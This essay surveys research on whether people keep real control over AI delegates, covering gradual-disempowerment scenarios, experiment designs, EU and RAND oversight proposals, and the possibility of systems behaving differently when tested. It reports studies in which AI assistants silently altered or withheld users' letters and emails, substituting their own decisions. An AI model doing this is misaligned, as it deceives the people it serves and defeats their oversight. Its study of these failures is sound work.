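Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a society can drift away from what people want while each AI system achieves the goals its users gave it. An example shows how this could happen. Our town and a neighbouring town compete for employers, and an AI delegate negotiates for each council. Each town can keep a fortnight's human review of its delegate's decisions or drop it so the delegate can act at once. Employers prefer fast decisions. If the two towns are equally fast, each gains 4 units of benefit from new jobs. If only one drops its review, it gains 8 and the other gains nothing. Each council also values keeping its own review at v units. The table lists our town's total first.

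| | Neighbour keeps its review | Neighbour drops its review |
|---|---|---|
| We keep ours | 4 + v, 4 + v | v, 8 |
| We drop ours | 8, v | 4, 4 |

Suppose v is 3. If the neighbour keeps its review, we get 8 by dropping ours and 7 by keeping it. If the neighbour drops its review, we get 4 by dropping ours and 3 by keeping it. Our delegate therefore serves us best by dropping the review, and the neighbour's delegate reaches the same conclusion about its own. Each town ends up with 4, although each would have had 7 if both had kept their reviews.

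Each delegate followed its own council faithfully and would have kept the review if the council had insisted. Yet both reviews disappear for every value of v below 4, whether the councils care nothing about human review or value it almost as much as their share of the jobs. Each council controls its delegate when tested separately, but the joint result stays the same across a wide range of changes in what both councils want.

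As in the five to two vote, people could change the result by acting together. A ballot combines the council members' choices, but the two towns would have to create a way to combine theirs. An agreement to keep both reviews would solve the problem if each town could verify that the other was complying.

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) describes similar situations in which AI systems never resist being switched off. An organisation that switches off its system may lose to competitors that don't, so it may have the power to stop the system only in name. Each organisation would like the others to switch off their systems first, so that it could outcompete them before switching off its own. Or people may depend on a system too much to shut it down, like the council whose budget system also ran the payroll. These are idealised scenarios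 rather than observations, but they show that obedient systems are not enough to give people joint control.

The problem is worse when competition is stronger. Suppose the faster town gained 5 units and the slower one 3, instead of 8 and 0. Both councils would then keep their reviews whenever v was above 1. The argument for gradual disempowerment is strongest where a slightly faster or cheaper competitor wins nearly everything, and much weaker where slower competitors can survive.

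### Could people vote to change course?

Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* reply that people would still have their votes, their shares and their seats on company boards. People with honest AI advisers could ask whether a proposed arrangement would leave them powerless, and choose another if it would. This would not require unusual public spirit, since shareholders and ministers generally want to keep their own power. If a few organisations escaped human control, everyone else could use the courts against them.

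This is a good answer to the worry that people would lose control without noticing. It is less effective against competition like the example's, where both councils could understand the table perfectly and still drop their reviews. An honest adviser can tell our council that both towns would do better with an agreement, but it can't make the neighbour sign one. The reply works better if the advisers can also negotiate agreements and check that everyone keeps them.

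Duvenaud makes a similar point about elections. He does not mainly fear that one party will take power and keep it. He expects whichever party wins to face so much competitive pressure that it cannot keep its promises about human oversight. If he is right, the first of these conditionals is true and the second is false:

(most voters want human oversight) > a party that promises it wins,

(most voters want human oversight) > human oversight continues.

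A country might resist this pressure if it were large enough to set its own terms, or if voters in rival countries wanted the same thing.

Critics can also question where the power would go. Competition between companies usually moves money from one group of owners to another, and the winning company's shareholders are still people. A slower organisation may fall somewhat behind without disappearing, and asking an AI system for advice takes very little time. Duvenaud, like Kulveit, answers with the example of kings who became figureheads. He also expects governments to deny citizens AI systems capable enough to organise effective protest, which would leave voters without the advisers the reply depends on. Both answers could be right, but neither shows that owners who still had legal power and good advice would fail to use it.

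Commenting on GideonF's post, Davidmanheim points out that disempowerment means losing control that people now have, yet a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy can't reliably make a particular company switch off a data centre today. Even a large majority could not do it quickly, because laws protect the company. He thinks critics could reasonably object that companies ignored laws and a few people held great power long before AI had much to do with it. David Krueger, another co-author of the paper, replied that he tends to see gradual disempowerment as a continuation of older trends, whereas Duvenaud puts more weight on what changes once people are no longer needed.

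Majorities accept some of these limits, such as a company's right to a hearing before the state closes it, for good reasons. Such limits take away less control if voters can change the law that imposes them. But Davidmanheim is right that any claim about lost control needs a starting point. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. That would measure delegation, which need not reduce control. It would be more informative to track how often policy changes when a large majority wants it to, and to compare the result with the 43% in Gilens and Page's data rather than with an imaginary democracy where majorities always get their way.

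## How the test has been run on people and AI systems

Researchers can often give the same AI software different instructions on the same day and compare what it does. The conclusions they can draw depend on what they change and what they keep the same. Researchers who study governments cannot run a similar experiment, because they cannot give voters new preferences and watch whether policy changes.

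### Three kinds of experiment

In a preference experiment, the tester changes the principal's preference and keeps the system and the facts the same. Someone testing the council's system would load the same bridge reports and waiting lists each time, pick roads, clinics, schools or parks at random, tell the system that the council wants it, and record where the money goes. If roads get the money in 18 of the 20 runs in which the council wants roads, the estimate of Pr(F = roads | do(P = roads)) is 90%.

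This design tests the four conditionals more directly than any other, but it is hard to run on people because experimenters cannot give a councillor a sincere wish for parks. They can pay people to pursue an assigned goal, but someone paid to seek a park may read the reports less carefully than someone who has campaigned for one. A preference experiment also starts from existing preferences, so it cannot show whether an adviser shaped them.

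An advice experiment keeps the person's evidence the same and changes the AI's recommendation. Ruth and some other members could all read that the bridge has failed its inspection, while the system recommends roads to half of them and clinics to the rest. If the two halves vote differently, the recommendation caused the difference. That doesn't show that the members have lost control, since it is sensible to give weight to an adviser that is usually right. The result is more informative if the recommendation is clearly wrong on the evidence, because then only members who overrule it are still responding to the bridge's condition. The experiment ends with the vote, so it can't show whether the money is spent as the members voted.

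A presence experiment compares people who use the AI with people who do not. Rahman and colleagues similarly compared having conversations with a chatbot to reading a fixed text. This design measures the AI's whole effect, including unintended effects. It does not show which feature of the AI caused these effects. People who do worse without the AI may also still have had more control.

### Overruling wrong advice

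One way to estimate what people would have decided alone is to ask for their answer before they see the AI's. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, base two requirements on this idea. Let H be the set of answers that a person thinks possible, C the set that the AI suggests after seeing H, and Y the correct answer. In the simplest version, the requirements are:

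- Counterfactual harm: Pr(Y is not in C | Y is in H) ≤ ε. The AI should rarely drop a correct answer that the person already had.
- Complementarity: Pr(Y is in C | Y is not in H) ≥ 1 − δ. The AI should usually supply the correct answer when the person has missed it.

The user sets limits, ε and δ, on two kinds of error, and the method adjusts the AI's suggestions as the correct answers come in. The method kept both kinds of error within these limits in simulated medical diagnosis and in a picture-reasoning task with human participants. Changing the limits predictably changed the accuracy of people's own decisions.

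These are good standards for advice, but a person can benefit from advice that meets them without controlling anything. Suppose Ruth judges whether each of 100 bridges is safe. By herself, she would judge 70 correctly. The AI judges 90 correctly and is equally likely to be wrong whether she is right or wrong. It therefore contradicts 7 of her 70 correct answers and corrects 27 of her 30 mistakes, which meets both requirements with ε and δ at 0.1. If she always copies its answer, she judges 90 bridges correctly instead of 70 but never overrules the AI.

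To find out whether she can overrule the AI, we have to look at the ten bridges it got wrong. She would have been right about seven of them without the AI, but with it she is right about none. Ten cases are too few for a good estimate, so an experimenter would probably have to plant more mistakes. If there were too many, she would learn to distrust an AI that she normally has good reason to trust.

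### A letter that carried out another decision

*When History Overrides Intent* reports an experiment with a substituted letter, in which people had to catch a change to their own decision instead of a factual mistake. The researcher recruited 360 American adults online in July 2026. Each managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up and worked with an AI assistant on a letter urging other investors to join. Later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All 360 participants then chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling the investment.

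The researcher had scripted all the assistant's replies. Participants all gave the same instruction, and each received one of six replies at random. Each group had 57 to 62 people.

| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 0% |
| Questioned the decision, citing a reason the person had given earlier | 46.8% | 0% |
| Questioned the decision without citing earlier reasons | 55.0% | 0% |
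| Asked whether the person wanted its opinion first | 60.7% | 0% |
| Openly opposed acting at once | 59.6% | 0% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 11.7% | 75.0% |

The 88.3% and 11.7% fidelity figures come from two separate groups of 60 people, so they show a difference between groups, not a change in any one person. In these groups, 53 and 52 people sent a letter of some kind, so anyone who checked only whether the task was finished would have seen no difference between the assistants.

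The altered letter appeared in full in the chat, but nothing marked the change. Participants could ask for revisions, and those who said the letter should announce their exit got a correct one. Only seven people sent a corrected letter. On average, participants thought the assistant that altered the letter questioned their decision about as little as the one that obeyed did. Most people who received the altered letter either missed the change or accepted it.

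Some people may have welcomed the substitution. After the letters were sent, 42 people in the substitution group said they now preferred to suspend the investment. So did 26 in the obedient assistant's group, although nearly everyone there had sent a cancellation. If we judge the letters by these later preferences, the obedient assistant loses its advantage, because at least 34 people in the substitution group had sent the letter they now wanted, compared with at most 34 in the obedient assistant's group.

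These later wishes are a poor standard because people stated them after acting and may have adjusted them to what they had done. Carroll and colleagues found the same weakness in judging influence by a person's final preferences. Even by that standard, 11 people had sent a suspension letter while still wanting to cancel.

Everyone started out wanting to cancel, so the experiment did not vary what people wanted. To estimate responsiveness, we would need another group who wanted to suspend. If nobody in that group sent a cancellation, then wanting to cancel would raise the chance of sending one from 0% to 88% with the obedient assistant, but only to 12% with the assistant that substituted its own decision.

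The assistants that objected openly also reduced the number of people who cancelled, but every letter sent in those groups was faithful. Some people may have used the interruption to reconsider, which is a way of exercising control, while others may have given up. Even an assistant that only asked permission to give an opinion cut the share of people who sent a letter to 60.7%.

The researcher left out 125 people who took part during a technical problem at the recruitment platform, but including them hardly changes the figures for substitution. A more serious limit is that no real money was at stake, and someone withdrawing their own savings would probably have read the letter more carefully. Participants also couldn't edit the letter themselves.

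### Delegates with a history

A scripted assistant can show how people react to substitution but not how often real systems do it, so the same paper also tested six AI models. Each held a ten-round conversation with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. The executive defended the removal in some conversations, wavered in others, and came to regret it in the rest. The executive then changed course. An executive who had defended the removal or wavered asked for a letter offering Alex the job back, while one who had come to regret it asked for an announcement that the company would look for someone else.

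In another test, each model helped a simulated founder think through taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked the model for an email telling the board. The table shows how many letters about Alex each model wrote in 45 attempts, how many of those it changed without being asked, and what happened to the 15 emails to the board.

| Model | Letters written | Letters changed | Emails: faithful / altered / withheld |
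|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 8 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the emails) | 45 | 9 | 0 / 13 / 2 |

The ranking of the models depends on what we count. Claude wrote the fewest letters, but in 38 of the 41 cases where it didn't write one, it asked the executive to explain or reconsider. The executive had given no reason for the reversal, and a good human assistant might have asked for one too. The test also counted only the first reply, so Claude might still have written the letter later in the conversation. DeepSeek wrote nearly every letter but changed 29 of them, mostly by adding apologies, self-blame or conciliatory language. In the altered emails to the board, it turned the founder's decision to stay private into a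 pause or a delay. That is a more serious failure of control than an open objection, because the founder may never learn of the change.

Part of this study works as a preference experiment because the executive wanted Alex back in some cases and wanted to close the role in others. Kimi followed the executive much more readily when asked to close the role. It wrote 14 of 15 announcements closing it, but 12 of 30 letters offering Alex the job. Claude resisted both kinds of request.

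The researcher also gave five of the models the same instructions in new conversations. These models wrote all 130 letters, whichever outcome the instruction called for. They had no fixed objection to either outcome, and resisted only when the instruction contradicted the earlier conversation. A company that tested its assistant only in new conversations would have concluded that it always followed instructions.

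Two AI models judged whether each letter had changed. They agreed on 167 of the 197 letters, and the researcher decided the rest. All the users were simulated, and newer models may behave differently, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often delegates fail in ordinary use. The results do show that a delegate can complete a task without carrying out the decision behind it.

### Replaying a single decision

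Repeated runs show how often a system follows an instruction, but a council with a complaint about last month's payment wants to know what the system would have done on that occasion if the council had asked for roads. Many AI systems choose partly at random, so another run may give a different answer even with the same instruction.

Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, estimate the answer with Pearl's three steps, which infer the background conditions, change one thing and recalculate the rest. Their agent is a language model, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives each possible token v a probability Pᵥ. The software then draws a random number Uᵥ for each token and picks

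the token v with the largest log Pᵥ + Uᵥ.

The sampler draws its random numbers from the Gumbel distribution so that each token is chosen with the probability the model assigns to it. An operator who has stored these numbers can reuse them to rerun the agent with a different instruction.

Suppose the council's system uses this rule to choose between roads and clinics, and gives a 70% probability to whichever the council wants. The stored numbers are 2.0 for clinics and 0.5 for roads. The council wants clinics, so the totals, using natural logarithms, are 1.64 for clinics and −0.70 for roads, and clinics get the money. If the council had wanted roads, the totals would have been 0.80 for clinics and 0.14 for roads, and clinics would still have got the money. Over many payments, the council's wish would change the outcome 40% of the time.

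Another system could draw a whole number from one to ten, fund the use the council wants if the number is seven or lower, and otherwise fund the other use. It would also satisfy the council 70% of the time, but a different wish would have changed every payment. A replay can therefore help settle a dispute about one payment, but repeated runs are a better guide to the council's overall control, as they are with the two coin-tossing systems.

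Chance also affects what happens after the agent acts, and nobody can store that randomness, so Farzaneh and colleagues infer it with a simulator. They tested the method on an agent that set up a mobile-phone base station from a written request, using 300 pairs of original and altered requests. In 100 test cases, replay reduced the average error in estimates of data speed by 46% and of delay by a third, compared with a fresh run of the network. The method can also give several candidate answers, calibrated so that at least one is very likely to be close to the truth.

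The network in this test was a simulation, so the researchers could run it again under identical conditions to find the true answer. A council could replay its system's choice if the provider had kept the random numbers. The council would find it much harder to determine how builders and residents would have responded to a different choice.

### Asking drivers about control

Interviews can cover situations that would be dangerous to stage. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) applied tracking and tracing to 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. These systems steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The researchers looked at whether the car met drivers' expectations (tracking) and whether people understood the system and accepted responsibility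 for it (tracing).

The car failed to meet expectations for reasons including technical limits, bad weather and poor infrastructure. Tracing depended on how consistently drivers followed safety rules, how confident they were and which of the two systems they used.

An earlier paper on the same interviews gives counts. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched 99 usable transcripts for passages that mentioned a manoeuvre close to words about safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver expected. Added up over accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane, the results are:

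| What the driver felt | Car did as expected | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Drivers never described feeling unsafe when the car did what they expected. In the 50 passages about safety where the car did not do what they expected, they still felt safe in 13. One driver almost always kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking, which is a literal case of what Pettit calls virtual control. Another was impressed when the car moved into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be. The researchers counted this as a failure of tracking because the car had not done what the driver expected. But the driver presumably also wanted to make good time, so the car served that distal reason while departing from a proximal one.

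The counts measure agreement between the car and its driver, which is weaker than tracking. A car that can only stay in its lane will satisfy every driver who wants to stay in lane. To test tracking, researchers could ask some drivers to aim for a quick trip and others for a smooth one, then check whether the car drove differently. The sample is also unusual, since the researchers found drivers mainly through groups of Tesla enthusiasts, and Tesla had granted access to the Beta partly based on drivers' safety scores.

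The interviews are more informative about tracing, because an interviewer can ask about a person's understanding and sense of responsibility. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) proposes that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, a car that drives better may weaken its driver's readiness to step in.

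*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a method that scores how much meaningful control each person involved with an automated car can exert over it. The method requires assessors to identify these people, but they would still have to find out whether the car would have behaved differently if those people had decided differently.

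### What a test can miss

Most of these studies vary or record what people say they want. A statement such as "the council wants roads" is not a reason for funding roads, and a system could follow it perfectly without taking into account that a bridge had failed. An experimenter could test responsiveness to reasons by adding a failed bridge inspection to the files and leaving the instruction unchanged.

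The experimenter then has to decide what the right response would be. Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that weighing reasons against each other does not always favour a single option. If the case for clinics and the case for schools are too different to rank, a slightly longer waiting list may not settle the matter, and a system that still chose schools would not have failed. The test is clearest when one reason plainly outweighs the rest, but a council needs the least help in those cases. Tracking can refer to intentions, plans or values, so two tests of it may also measure quite different things.

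The number of situations tested also limits what the results can show. If a council tries fifty instructions, chosen at random from the kinds it normally gives, and the system follows all of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level. A system that failed that often would pass all fifty trials one time in twenty. Rare situations, such as a collapsed bridge during an election, would probably not be among the fifty.

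A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this without advanced AI. Their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A provider could build an AI system to do the same, or a capable system might recognise a test and have reasons of its own for passing. Testers can make tests harder to detect by mixing trial instructions with real ones and varying when they arrive, but the council then needs a way to stop a trial payment before it reaches the bank.

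### What the law and auditors look for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

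Article 14 requires more than a person's presence, because overseers must be able to reverse an output, which is a counterfactual power. But it covers only what overseers are able to do, and sets no minimum for how often they must catch mistakes. Participants in the letter experiment could read the letter, ask for a correction or refuse to send it, and 45 of 60 still sent the wrong one. The article also protects the overseer's power over the system, which may give a council little control if the overseer works for someone else.

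Software engineers have a practical way to test whether someone can reject an action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes advisory reviews, which can record a rejection but leave the rejected action possible, from effective gates, where a rejection changes what the system can do next. The council could reject a trial payment and check whether the bank still receives it. This would test whether a rejection works, but not whether anyone would notice a payment that should be rejected.

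The American research organisation RAND is working on a broader check. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose tracking which groups of people and AI systems are decisive, meaning they can settle an outcome by agreeing on it. They would measure how decisive power is distributed, how small the smallest decisive groups are, and who belongs to them. They also recommend considering a minimum human presence in these groups for high-stakes decisions.

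Whether a group is decisive depends on counterfactuals, so these measures come close to applying the simple test to majorities. The proposed minimum number of humans is less reliable. If any four of the seven council members can move the surplus, each of the smallest decisive groups has four people. If the AI system must also agree, each has four people and the system. Both arrangements meet a minimum of four humans, but in the second even a unanimous council can't move the surplus without the system's consent. It would be better to require that at least one decisive group be made up only of humans.

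RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes "agency audits", still under development, which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the AI's authority is. He puts more weight on trends than on single measurements, and also worries about AI systems that control which options people see.

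More time and narrower authority give people a better chance to respond, but do not show that they do. Override rates are also ambiguous. If a council reverses three payments out of 400, the system may be following the members' wishes, or the members may have stopped reviewing the payments. Auditors could tell which by planting a few payments that the members have already said they do not want and counting how many they stop.
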